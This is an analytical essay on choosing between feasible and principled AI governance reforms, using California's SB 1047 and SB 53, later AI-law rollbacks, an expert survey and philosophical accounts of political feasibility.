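# Pragmatic and Principled Choice in Governance Reform: When the Feasible Outcome Is Not the Right One

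## The choice between the reform that can pass and the reform that is right

A governance reform changes the laws, public bodies or binding policies that control how people develop and use a technology. Supporters of a reform often find that the version with a good chance of adoption is not the one they think is right, and they have to decide how to respond. Political philosophers and economists considered this problem long before anyone proposed a law on artificial intelligence (AI). AI has made the problem more acute because legislators are writing the first rules for a technology that its developers keep changing.

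California offers an unusually clear example. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly one year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator. Both bills dealt with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and aimed at catastrophes rather than everyday harms such as biased hiring software.

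### What the two bills required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers, before training a very large model, to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. Before release, they would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". That meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or certain crimes by a model acting with little human oversight. The bill's strongest provision would have prohibited developers from releasing a model if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable.

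SB 53 contains no such ban (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and they must comply with it, but each company decides how strict its framework is.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million in training cost | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
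| Release | Ban where the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; a public report with each new model |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; the company describes its own use of outside assessors |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No |
| Identity checks on buyers of large amounts of computing | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
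| Highest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| New oversight body | Board of Frontier Models, nine members | None |

Both bills protect whistleblowers, though SB 53 covers a smaller group of employees, and both provide for a public computing cluster for researchers. Under SB 1047 a developer would have had to report the theft of a model if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, while SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A first violation involving a $100 million model could have brought a $10 million fine under SB 1047, ten times the cap in SB 53. But SB 1047 reserved those fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, whereas SB 53 lets the state's Attorney General seek a fine for a missing document or a broken promise before anyone gets hurt.

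A year before SB 53, Anthropic (2024), one of the frontier developers, warned in a letter to Newsom about SB 1047 that transparency alone would let companies declare very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 goes a little further, since a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, though not for writing a weak one.

### Who wanted what

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) lists three advocacy groups as sponsors of the first bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed it. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

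In 2025 Economic Security California Action and Encode came back as sponsors of SB 53, with a third group, the Secure AI Project. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) also lists the California Democratic Party and the state labour federation in support. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed this bill as well. (No frontier developer appears on either side of that list, though a company can take a position without appearing on it.)

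The much weaker SB 53 did not win over the trade associations or do noticeably better than SB 1047 in the state Senate. An encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, puts the final Senate vote on SB 1047 at 30 to 9, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) puts the vote on SB 53 at 29 to 8. The gap was wider in the Assembly, where SB 1047 received 48 votes in favour and SB 53 received 59, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Both bills had enough votes to reach the governor, but he signed only SB 53.

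His stated reasons only partly explain the difference. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. SB 53 does not meet this objection. It keeps the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test, which narrows its coverage further. It does more to meet his demand for rules with a firmer basis in evidence. After the veto he convened a group of experts, and SB 53 turns several recommendations from the group's June 2025 report into law. The threshold is also easier to defend in SB 53, since a disclosure duty that falls on the wrong companies does far less damage than a release ban that does. Still, a reformer who read the veto message as a list of repairs would have widened the bill rather than narrowed it.

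### Four terms

The *feasible reform* is the best available reform that has a good chance of passing now. For people who wanted strict rules in September 2025, that was SB 53. The *right reform* is the one a person judges morally best or required, whether or not it can pass now, so people with different moral or factual views about AI may choose different reforms. The *status quo* is the rules that stay in force if no reform passes. After the veto of SB 1047, these were general law, such as ordinary liability for damage, and any voluntary safety commitments the companies had made. *Holding out* means refusing an available reform to keep pressing for a better one. A senator who voted against SB 53 because it lacked SB 1047's audit requirement would have been holding out.

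Whether a reform counts as the feasible one or the right one depends on when it is judged and by whom, and the people making the choice can find it hard to tell. In August 2024 nobody could rule out that SB 1047 was the feasible reform, and its supporters had tried to make it so. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists what Wiener conceded six weeks before the veto. Wiener dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and limited fines to cases of harm or imminent danger. He replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on adapting an existing model. Anthropic placed the amended bill halfway between its own proposal and the original bill.

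### The usefulness-feasibility tradeoff

Some writers on AI governance call the general pattern the usefulness-feasibility tradeoff. Usefulness is how much a proposal is expected to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) if it takes effect, and feasibility is how likely it is to take effect. In their example, an AI company chooses between two safety standards. Under the first, an outside organisation audits the company intensively every quarter, and the company must show strong evidence of safety before any training run above a certain size. Under the second, the company audits itself, with a fair amount of freedom in how it does so, and reports to an outside organisation anything its own team identifies as dangerous. Other things equal, the company will prefer the second standard because it costs less, but that standard also reduces the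 risk less.

SB 53 resembles the second standard quite closely. SB 1047 was more like the first, though its audits were yearly and it required a protocol before training rather than proof of safety.

The tradeoff has exceptions. Cybersecurity may be one, since even a purely selfish company has reason to guard its models against theft, and doing so also benefits the public. What is feasible can also change. Many people who run AI companies worry about catastrophe, and they will accept more from a reformer who can show clearly why a measure would help. This works less well when the two sides fear different things, for instance when the company worries about misuse and the reformer about accidents.

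A simple way to compare two reforms is to multiply the good each would do by its chance of adoption. If a strict standard would do five times as much good as a lax one, it is the better one to campaign for whenever its chance of adoption is more than a fifth as high. This method has two problems. First, the two chances are not independent. Once a company agrees to the lax standard, it may face less pressure to adopt the strict one, an effect known as crowding out. Second, the method requires people to agree on how to measure the good a reform would do, and they did not agree on this in the California fight.

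### Three questions

People who argue about such cases tend to confuse three questions: which reform is right, which one a person should support given the available options, and what that person should say about it in public. The answers can differ without contradicting each other.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, objected to SB 1047 on the first question. In an August 2024 letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she argued that the bill relied on safety tests and standards that did not exist yet. She found little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harms from AI but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, which the bill largely ignored. She also expected developers to stop releasing open-source models if the law held them liable for other people's misuse. Lofgren objected to the bill's substance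 rather than its political feasibility, so a better chance of passage would have made matters worse in her eyes.

On who should regulate, OpenAI and Anthropic differed mainly on the second question. Both wrote letters dated 21 August 2024. OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047, arguing that national security risks belong with the federal government and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It was in effect holding out for a federal law. Anthropic granted that such risks might in theory be best handled at the federal level, but it doubted that Congress would act in time and expected serious misuse to become possible in as little as one to three years. The two companies held similar views of the ideal regulator but reached opposite conclusions about the bill because they judged the alternative differently.

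The third question is how candid a supporter should be about its doubts, which the decision to support a bill does not settle. Anthropic told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain of this, and listed the provisions it still disliked. A supporter with the same opinion could have endorsed the bill warmly and left out its doubts.

### What a person can do with a weaker offer

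Someone who cannot get the right reform passed can accept a weaker one and treat the matter as closed, or refuse it and leave the status quo in place. Another option is to accept the weaker reform and keep pressing for the right one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that supporters see the act as a critical first step. The act itself leaves room for later changes. Its findings acknowledge that legislation may one day be needed for smaller developers too, and it directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year.

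The other is to refuse and build support for something better. Newsom did a version of this when he vetoed SB 1047 and set experts to work on its successor. Some campaigners for a pause, meaning a halt or deliberate slowing of the development of more capable models, draw a more combative lesson from the veto. They argue that if the industry fought so mild a bill, moderation gains nothing, and reformers should put their effort into changing what the public will demand. The claim about moderation now looks weak, because SB 53, a still milder bill, became law within a year over the objections of the trade associations. The campaigners can reply that SB 53 is too weak to count, but whether they are right depends on what the act achieves.

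### Why the labels settle nothing

The people involved would not have accepted a description of SB 53 as the pragmatic choice and SB 1047 as the principled one. Calvin, whose organisation sponsored SB 1047, called it light-touch and common-sense, and the Assembly committee's staff thought its core duties were "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. A campaigner for a pause would already have seen SB 1047 as the diluted option.

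Opponents of regulation have principles too. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) compared SB 1047 to a law making an engine's designer liable for every dangerous car someone else might build around it. The comparison rests on a serious moral claim, that the person who does the harm should bear the liability. Opponents must also decide what to concede. The Chamber held that no amendment could repair the bill. OpenAI accepted targeted state laws on deepfakes and bias in hiring. Anthropic negotiated over the bill's text and got many of its amendments. Like reformers, a business group that thinks every state AI law is a mistake still has to decide whether to compromise, by helping to draft a mild law, or hold out and risk a harsh one later.

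Companies use "pragmatic" for the rules they prefer. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, describes the debate as stuck in a "false choice between over-regulation and no regulation" and offers a middle way. For frontier models, an independent organisation with industry backing and federal oversight would set safety standards and verify voluntary audits. SB 1047, which Google opposed, would have made audits compulsory. Google may be right that its scheme would work better than a state mandate, but calling the scheme pragmatic is no evidence for that, and almost any proposal can be presented as a middle way if its author chooses the extremes. In a compromise, each side accepts terms it thinks worse than its own proposal in order to reach agreement, and Google's plan is so far only its own proposal. Whether it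 is pragmatic in any useful sense depends on how likely Congress is to adopt it and on what Google would accept in its place.

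## What it means for a reform to be feasible

People who call a reform infeasible may mean that nothing anyone did could bring it about. More often they mean that the people who could bring it about do not intend to. Either way, they predict that the reform will not pass, but everyone is excused for that failure if the reform is impossible, and hardly anyone is if the obstacle is unwillingness. Much of the philosophical work on feasibility is an attempt to distinguish these two claims.

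### Hard limits, soft limits and the chance of success

Recent work on feasibility draws mainly on *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012), which starts from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if people could actually bring it about. The paper turns this idea into two tests, which Hamlin (2017) quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways*. The first is a yes-or-no test. An outcome fails if bringing it about would conflict with a hard constraint, a limit such as logic or the laws of physics that nobody can breach. The second test is a matter of degree and concerns soft constraints, such as public opinion or party interest, which make success less likely without ruling it out and which can change. One outcome is more feasible than another if, given the soft constraints, an agent who tries to bring it about has a better chance of succeeding.

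The yes-or-no test rules out very little in politics. Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, gives the example of strikers who make a logically impossible demand, that every worker in the country earn more than the country's average wage. A law requiring every AI company to be safer than the average AI company would fail the test for the same reason. SB 1047 broke no law of logic or nature, so it was feasible throughout by this test.

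The phrase "an agent who tries" comes from *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (Brennan and Southwood 2007), which defines feasibility as a reasonable probability of success, conditional on trying. The paper uses two examples to show why feasibility differs from both likelihood and bare possibility. In the first, a father is so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed rather than watch his daughter's hockey game, but it would be odd to call his going infeasible, since he would get there if he tried. In the second, someone with no medical training faces a patient who needs brain surgery. No law of nature stops this person from operating successfully, but the attempt would almost certainly fail.

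In symbols, the feasibility of a reform R for an agent A is P(R | A tries). An ordinary forecast also depends on whether A will try at all:

P(R) = P(A tries) × P(R | A tries) + P(A does not try) × P(R | A does not try)

The father will almost certainly not try, but he would almost certainly succeed if he did.

Nobody has settled how high the chance must be. Brennan and Southwood ask only that it be reasonable. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, assumes at least 50% but is open to a higher or lower figure. Gilabert thinks any fixed line is a mistake, because options on the same side of it can still differ in ways that matter to a decision. In his example, strikers must choose between demanding a 10% raise and a 20% raise, both of which are possible and could be called feasible. If the larger raise is very unlikely and the workers are desperately poor, they have good reason to settle for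 the smaller one, whereas workers who are getting by can risk demanding more.

Some critics reject the division into hard and soft constraints, but Silva defends it in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*. Even if the division holds, it can be hard to tell which kind of constraint a reform faces. Hamlin points out that many limits depend on what people know at the time. Space flight, for example, was infeasible in the early twentieth century and routine by the end of it. Zoe Lofgren described a limit of this sort when she complained that SB 1047 relied on safety tests nobody had yet devised. No statute could have made developers run those tests in 2024, but a few years of research might produce them.

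Hamlin also warns against judging the feasibility of actions one at a time. An advocacy group may be able to afford a campaign for a strict bill or a campaign for a mild one, but not both.

### Whose trying counts

Suppose a bill requiring outside audits of frontier developers has a 2% chance of becoming law if one advocacy group campaigns for it, and a 30% chance if fifty groups do. Is the bill feasible?

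For the single group it is not, on any ordinary reading of "reasonable probability". For the fifty together it is fifteen times more feasible, though it would still fall short of Stemplowska's 50%. (If each of the fifty had its own independent 2% chance, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The lower figure of 30% makes sense if the campaigns tend to fail together, for instance because they all face the same governor.)

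A forecaster also needs the chance that all fifty groups join. If that chance is 10%, and one group campaigns alone otherwise, the bill's overall chance is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2%, or 4.8%. So one person can put the bill's chance at 2%, another at 30% and a third at about 5% without disagreeing about the facts, because they have different agents in mind.

Brennan and Southwood insist that the agent who has the duty must be the same agent whose chance of success is in question, and the word "we" makes it easy to confuse the two. A campaigner makes this mistake by arguing that because "we", meaning all fifty groups, could win the audit bill, this one small group must spend its whole budget on it. It is at least as common to make the opposite mistake and argue that the movement should not ask for the bill because this group could not win it alone.

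Fifty separate groups may not count as an agent at all. Stemplowska doubts that every collection of people does. Her example is everyone on Earth touching their own nose next Tuesday. Billions of people have no way to decide on this together, so it is plainly not one of the most feasible projects in the world. The definition based on trying implies that it is, because nearly everyone would succeed if they all tried. She distinguishes what everyone could do from what one person could get everyone to do, and argues that the nose-touching is infeasible in both senses. On her account, a joint action is feasible only if some incentive would lead each participant to do their part, and only if they are in a position to know what that part is without learning it from the offer of the incentive.

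Stemplowska tests this on a case from the philosopher David Estlund. Two doctors, Slice and Patch, could save a patient if one operated and the other stitched the wound, but surgery without stitching would only make the death agonising. Each intends to play golf whatever the other does. Stemplowska concludes that saving the patient is not feasible for them if they cannot communicate and each has good reason to expect the other to be absent. In that case, neither has failed in a duty to operate.

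Advocacy groups are in a much better position than the two doctors because they can call each other. This weakens a group's excuse that the others would never have joined, at least if it did not ask them, but it does not raise the 2% to 30%. A single group can try to build the coalition, but its chance of succeeding is a separate question from what the coalition could achieve.

The same point applies to people with a great deal of power. In September 2024, enacting SB 1047 was highly feasible for Gavin Newsom, who only had to sign it. The outcome was far less certain for the bill's sponsors, because it depended on him. Saying that the bill was infeasible because the governor would not accept it correctly describes the sponsors' situation, but Newsom could not have used that to explain his veto.

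### From "cannot" to "need not"

The usual argument from infeasibility has a short form and a longer one. The short form runs:

1. An agent ought to bring about a reform only if it is feasible for that agent to do so.
2. It is not feasible for this agent to bring about the strict reform.
3. So it is not the case that this agent ought to bring it about.

The longer form adds a step that people seldom state:

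4. If nobody ought to bring about the strict reform, then justice does not require it, and its absence wrongs no one.

The opening premise is a version of the old principle that "ought implies can". Brennan and Southwood defend it as part of what the word "ought" means. Telling someone what they ought to do is like giving them advice, and advice is useless if they have no real chance of following it. They worry that duties with no tie to feasibility would be irrelevant to people as they are.

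The best-known objection concerns people who make things infeasible for themselves. Adams promises to meet Brown at six o'clock, but at five he goes to a cinema 65 minutes from their meeting place because he wants to see the film. He can then no longer keep his promise, so the principle implies that he no longer ought to keep it, which seems to reward him for breaking it. A legislature could do the same thing by cutting a regulator's staff and then announcing that inspecting AI companies is infeasible.

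Brennan and Southwood reply by separating what people should do from how they should regard what was done. At a quarter to six, nobody would advise Adams to be somewhere he cannot reach, but a sensible adviser would scold him and tell him to phone Brown and apologise. His guilt is still appropriate, because feasibility limits actions more strictly than attitudes. This seems right, and it means that the legislature's excuse would excuse less than it appears to. The legislators would have no duty to carry out inspections tomorrow with inspectors they no longer employ, but the public could still blame them for the cuts and ask them to hire inspectors.

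Even if both premises hold, the short argument shows only that an agent has no duty to bring the reform about, which is less than people often take from it. The agent could still be free to try, and perhaps even have a duty to try. Gilabert imagines a psychopath who will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck in a single draw. You certainly ought to draw a card, even though you cannot have a duty to draw the jack of hearts.

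The chance of picking the right card is one in 52, or 1.9%, almost exactly the single advocacy group's chance in the example above. So a 2% chance does not by itself make a campaign pointless when the stakes are very high. But picking a card uses up nothing, while a campaign uses up money and attention that might have won something else. A group that drops the audit bill because of the odds therefore needs to show that it has a better use for its budget, not just call the bill infeasible.

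### Unable or unwilling

In politics, most of the disagreement is about the second premise. *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (Carey, 2025) quotes Estlund's observation that dancing like a chicken in front of your boss is easy, though you will almost certainly never do it. Estlund adds that the same is true of some things morality may require. If a low likelihood were enough to make an action infeasible, anyone could escape a duty by being determined enough not to fulfill it.

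Estlund takes the point further than some of his allies would like. He argues that people too selfish to bring themselves to stop littering when it takes some extra effort ought to stop anyway. Gilabert objects that this is a poor example of inability, because it looks like a prediction that selfish people *won't* stop, which nobody takes as an excuse. He says real inability of the will is more like a phobia, and Estlund accepts that a phobia may excuse. Gilabert seems right about this, but the correction does little to weaken Estlund's position in political cases, where phobias are rare.

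Telling the two apart from the outside is harder. Stemplowska proposes asking whether any conceivable incentive would get the person to act, even one that nobody could really offer. Someone on the point of collapse from exhaustion could not stay awake for any reward, and so is unable. A legislator who opposes an audit requirement because it might cost her a seat would presumably support it if it made her seat safe, which makes her unwilling. (Stemplowska makes an exception for people who refuse only because they think the action wrong. They can still do it.)

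By this test, almost everything people call politically infeasible is a matter of someone's unwillingness. In *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, Wiens takes this as a reason to distrust accounts of feasibility that start by supposing people try. He argues that such accounts cannot capture many ordinary judgements of feasibility, because those judgements are about the obstacles that stop people from trying.

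The two sides disagree less once it is clear whose options are being assessed. The legislator can act despite her reluctance, so it does not excuse her. But her reluctance does limit what an advocate outside the legislature can achieve, and he would be foolish to ignore it when planning. He can fairly say that the audit bill is infeasible for him this year, but he would be wrong to accept the same claim from her.

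### Wrongs that nobody can put right

The unstated step from "nobody ought to bring this about" to "justice does not require it" would do the most to change what reformers aim for. Gheaus (2013) rejects this step in *The feasibility constraint on the concept of justice*. She argues that some regrettable situations are unjust even though no one can fix them, and accepts that there can therefore be injustice without perpetrators. She also thinks it is useful to call a situation unjust when it seems unfixable, because people can never be certain of the limits of their collective powers, and the label gives them something to aim at in case they are wrong about those limits.

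Suppose an automated system harms people in a country too poor to investigate it, and no foreign court will hear their case. Gheaus can say that these people are victims of injustice even if nobody has the power to compensate them, whereas on the view she attacks, they have suffered only a misfortune. She can add that discovering a remedy would create a duty to use it, but would not change whether they had suffered an injustice.

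A drawback of Gheaus's view is that "unjust" no longer implies that somebody has failed to do something, and a complaint addressed to no one can be hard to act on. Gilabert offers a way to keep most of what Gheaus wants with less of this drawback. He separates the question "Ought I to bring this about if it is feasible?" from the question "Ought I to bring this about given the constraints I face now?" A person can answer yes to the first and no to the second. When the answers differ because of a soft constraint, Gilabert thinks people may have a duty to expand their powers over time, which in politics includes widening what the public will accept.

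So a reformer can accept that the strict reform is out of reach and still believe it is the right one. Feasibility affects what she should do this year, but she would need a different argument to change her mind about what would be best.

### Passing a law and keeping it

Philosophers' examples usually end when the agent succeeds, but a law can still be weakened after it passes. This happened to two of the most ambitious AI laws passed in 2024 before their main duties took effect.

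That year Colorado enacted what the newsletter article *Free to Build* (2026) describes as the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. The law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to run risk management programmes, assess the systems' impact and guard against discrimination. On 14 May 2026, before it took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 189, which repealed it. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 and focuses on how organisations use AI. It requires disclosure and gives people a right to human review of important decisions, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

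The European Union delayed parts of its AI Act rather than repealing it. The act's strictest ordinary duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and the first of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

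Both laws were feasible in the sense that their supporters got them passed. But a reform has to survive long enough to bind someone before it has the intended effect, so the chance of adoption should be multiplied by the chance of surviving that long. A bill with a 60% chance of passing and a 30% chance of surviving has an 18% chance of binding anyone, while one with a 40% chance of passing and an 80% chance of surviving has a 32% chance. The bill that is easier to pass can therefore be less likely to have an effect. A distant start date may produce this pattern, because it softens opposition to the vote and then gives opponents two years to work on repeal.

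Two cases cannot establish that, and they differ. The European duties are still law, and companies may yet have to meet them in full. Coloradans will have a right to human review that they did not have before 2024. The danger can also come from another level of government. *Free to Build* also reports that in June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from enacting or enforcing laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. SB 53 imposes duties on the companies that develop frontier models, so it looks like the kind of law such a bill would suspend, no matter how secure its support is in California.

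### What European experts wanted and what they expected

For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate AI policies separately for how desirable and how likely they were. They used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that aims to bring out disagreement among experts rather than settle it. In April 2024 they invited 203 people who worked on European AI policy. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and nineteen the second, 29 different people in all. The first-round panel consisted of eight academics, seven people from think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, five policymakers from EU institutions and two people from industry.

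In the first round, the panel rated eight statements about the future on two scales from 1 to 5, where 3 was neutral. The averages were as follows.

| Statement (shortened) | How desirable | How likely |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global governance of AI exists by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar bodies on AI | 4.14 | 2.82 |
| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems form a core part of the EU's success | 3.95 | 3.09 |
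| The EU's AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| Safety concerns severely restrict larger models in the next few years | 3.33 | 2.68 |
| EU rules hinder innovation and drive companies abroad | 1.86 | 2.64 |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 1.67 | 4.18 |

The panel thought the two policies it wanted most were among the least likely, and it expected the outcome it wanted least more than any other. Ojanen and colleagues call this a desirability-probability gap and suggest that the speed of AI development and talk of a race between countries help explain it.

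These answers do show a gap, but "unlikely" overstates the result. On global governance, 37% of the panel chose one of the two "unlikely" options, 28% chose one of the two "likely" ones, and the rest were neutral. The average was 2.91, which is statistically indistinguishable from the neutral 3 with 22 answers spread this widely. The panel was highly enthusiastic about global governance but divided on how likely it was. It also had very few members from industry, which Ojanen and colleagues concede may have raised its faith in formal regulation.

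These numbers are also hard to read as judgements of feasibility because the experts were forecasting whether each thing would happen, P(R), not whether it would happen if governments tried. Setting up a citizen panel is well within the EU's powers, so an expert who rated it unlikely may have expected that nobody would bother, as with the father in bed. A low score for a global treaty is harder to interpret, because such a treaty could fail even if several large governments worked hard for it.

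In the second round, eighteen people rated what would keep the AI Act effective as the technology changes. Enough resources for enforcement rated highest, averaging 4.44 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for a definition of AI that does not depend on particular technologies and 3.39 for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that a law's durability depends more on political commitment than on drafting. The later delay to the high-risk duties is at least consistent with this.

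### The record of one claim: that slowing AI is infeasible

People often make claims about feasibility but seldom go back to check them. One claim now old enough to check dates from 2023, when many people in AI governance who favoured modest measures dismissed more ambitious proposals as infeasible, including global caps on computing power and an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Others in the field objected to their confidence, because governments had only begun to pay attention to AI and there was no record of how they respond to a technology that experts think might cause human extinction. These critics also noted that the people dismissing the proposals seemed quite sure of their political predictions, though they readily admitted that they could not predict the progress of AI.

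By September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were publicly endorsing a slower pace of development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" was another of these endorsements, which came from both employees and companies between July and September.

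Not everyone joined in. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

Anyone who predicted in 2023 that no leading developer would ever endorse slowing down was wrong. The companies' attitude was a soft constraint and it changed within three years, though we can't tell from the endorsements whether campaigners, events or commercial interest changed it. But the sceptics also doubted that governments would agree on global caps, and no such caps exist. In 2024 the Delphi panel leaned towards the view that severe restrictions on larger models were unlikely in the next few years, and Ojanen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this had so far proved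 correct.

A chief executive's endorsement of a slowdown is fairly weak evidence about P(A tries) in the formula above, since praising an idea is easier than acting on it. It provides little evidence about P(R | A tries), the chance that a slowdown would hold if its supporters made a serious attempt. That chance also depends heavily on who the agent is. A company can slow its own training whenever it likes, and some did so for a time in 2026, so a slowdown was always feasible for a single company, though unattractive. A slowdown that binds all companies needs the cooperation of those that disagree, and probably of several countries' governments too.

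Believing claims of this kind can also help make them true. Brennan and Southwood retell John Broome's story of a sick man who recovers sooner the more optimistic he is. Coalitions work in much the same way. If each of the fifty groups in the earlier example believes the audit bill is hopeless, none will join, and the bill's chance will stay near 2% or fall lower, which will seem to confirm their belief.

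The 2023 claims did harm because of how people used them. Southwood, in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, argues that the purpose of a feasibility claim is to settle which options deserve deliberation at all. Carey replies that such claims have several purposes, among them predicting what will happen, comparing options and allocating blame. Carey's view fits this episode better. On that view, someone could reasonably have predicted in 2023 that a global cap would not pass soon and still have thought it worth working out what one would require. Many people treated the prediction as a reason to skip that work. They also rarely said who was supposed to do the slowing, by how much or by what date, so in October 2026 a sceptic can still point to the missing treaty, and an optimist to Amodei's essay, without retracting anything they said in 2023.

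## How an ideal should guide a partial reform

A reformer who accepts that the strict reform isn't feasible this year still has to choose among the reforms that are. Her idea of the right reform might help or mislead her. She could treat it as a long-term goal and support whatever brings the law closer to it. She could set it aside and pick the best reform on offer. Or she could conclude that nobody can predict far enough ahead to use it as a guide. Philosophers have defended all three positions, and their disagreement depends partly on a theorem from economics.

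### The ideal as a destination

John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shaped the debate, divided the theory of justice into two parts. Ideal theory works out the principles of a just society, assuming that people comply with them and that conditions are favourable. Non-ideal theory deals with a world where many people do not comply and conditions are often bad. Rawls put ideal theory first because he thought the task of non-ideal theory was to work towards the ideal, usually in gradual steps. He held that each step should be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to succeed.

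A. John Simmons defends this order by asking what "likely to succeed" means. He argues that we cannot tell whether we are on the path to justice until we know what justice consists of, and that any measure of success "makes essential reference to the ultimate target" (quoted in Wiens 2014, *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*).

Simmons also worries about local optima. A hiker in fog who always walks uphill may end up on top of a small hill, where every step leads down. A reformer who always takes the largest available improvement can get stuck in the same way, for instance with a voluntary scheme that works just well enough that nobody wants to change it. If she had known what the best arrangement was, she might have passed up an early gain to keep that arrangement within reach. On this view, a supporter of SB 53 should ask both whether the act improves on the status quo and whether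 it leads towards compulsory audits.

### Ranking without an ideal

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist Amartya Sen rejected Rawls's order, in which the ideal comes first. He observed that people who fight injustice rarely expect a perfectly just world and instead want to remove visible wrongs that can be put right. To do this they have to compare the available options, and Sen argued that an ideal is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. His example was that knowing Everest is the world's highest mountain does not help anyone decide whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley.

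People also cannot rank options by how closely they resemble the ideal. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2019) quotes Sen's example of a person who prefers red wine to white. She may prefer either one to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is more like red wine than white wine is.

Sen's approach has a practical advantage, since people with different ideals can often agree on a ranking. A campaigner for a pause and a company that wants light regulation will not agree on the best AI law, but both may think protecting whistleblowers is better than not protecting them.

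The best reply to Sen is the problem of the small hill. People who rank reforms only by their immediate effects may choose one that blocks something much better. Sen's defenders can answer that a careful comparison will also count the loss of any better reform that is blocked later. This answer works in principle, but a reformer cannot forecast every distant consequence of every bill. She must choose which possible futures to examine, and even a rough ideal helps her choose.

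### Steering by an ideal that is out of sight

Wiens calls the position of Rawls and Simmons the Target View, and he thinks people cannot see far enough ahead to use an ideal as a target. He compares the ideal world with the best world people could reach from where they are, given the money, institutions, technology and motivation they have or could build up. He assumes that people ought to aim for the best reachable world.

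If the ideal is out of reach, it and the best reachable world have different histories, and there is no reason to expect the path to one to lead to the other. If the ideal is within reach, it is the best reachable world, but a reformer needs evidence of that before she relies on it. Either way, she has to know roughly what the limits of feasibility are. Wiens grants that people can sometimes work this out for limited changes over a few years. He thinks it is beyond human ability for fundamental changes over a long period, because each change alters the resources available for the next.

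He proposes working backwards from failures instead. A reformer identifies an arrangement that does worse than a known alternative, finds out why, compares remedies, and recommends one that, as far as anyone can tell, leaves room for later improvement. In AI governance, a reformer might start with a company that hid the result of a dangerous test and ask what allowed it to do so, without needing to know what the perfect regulator looks like.

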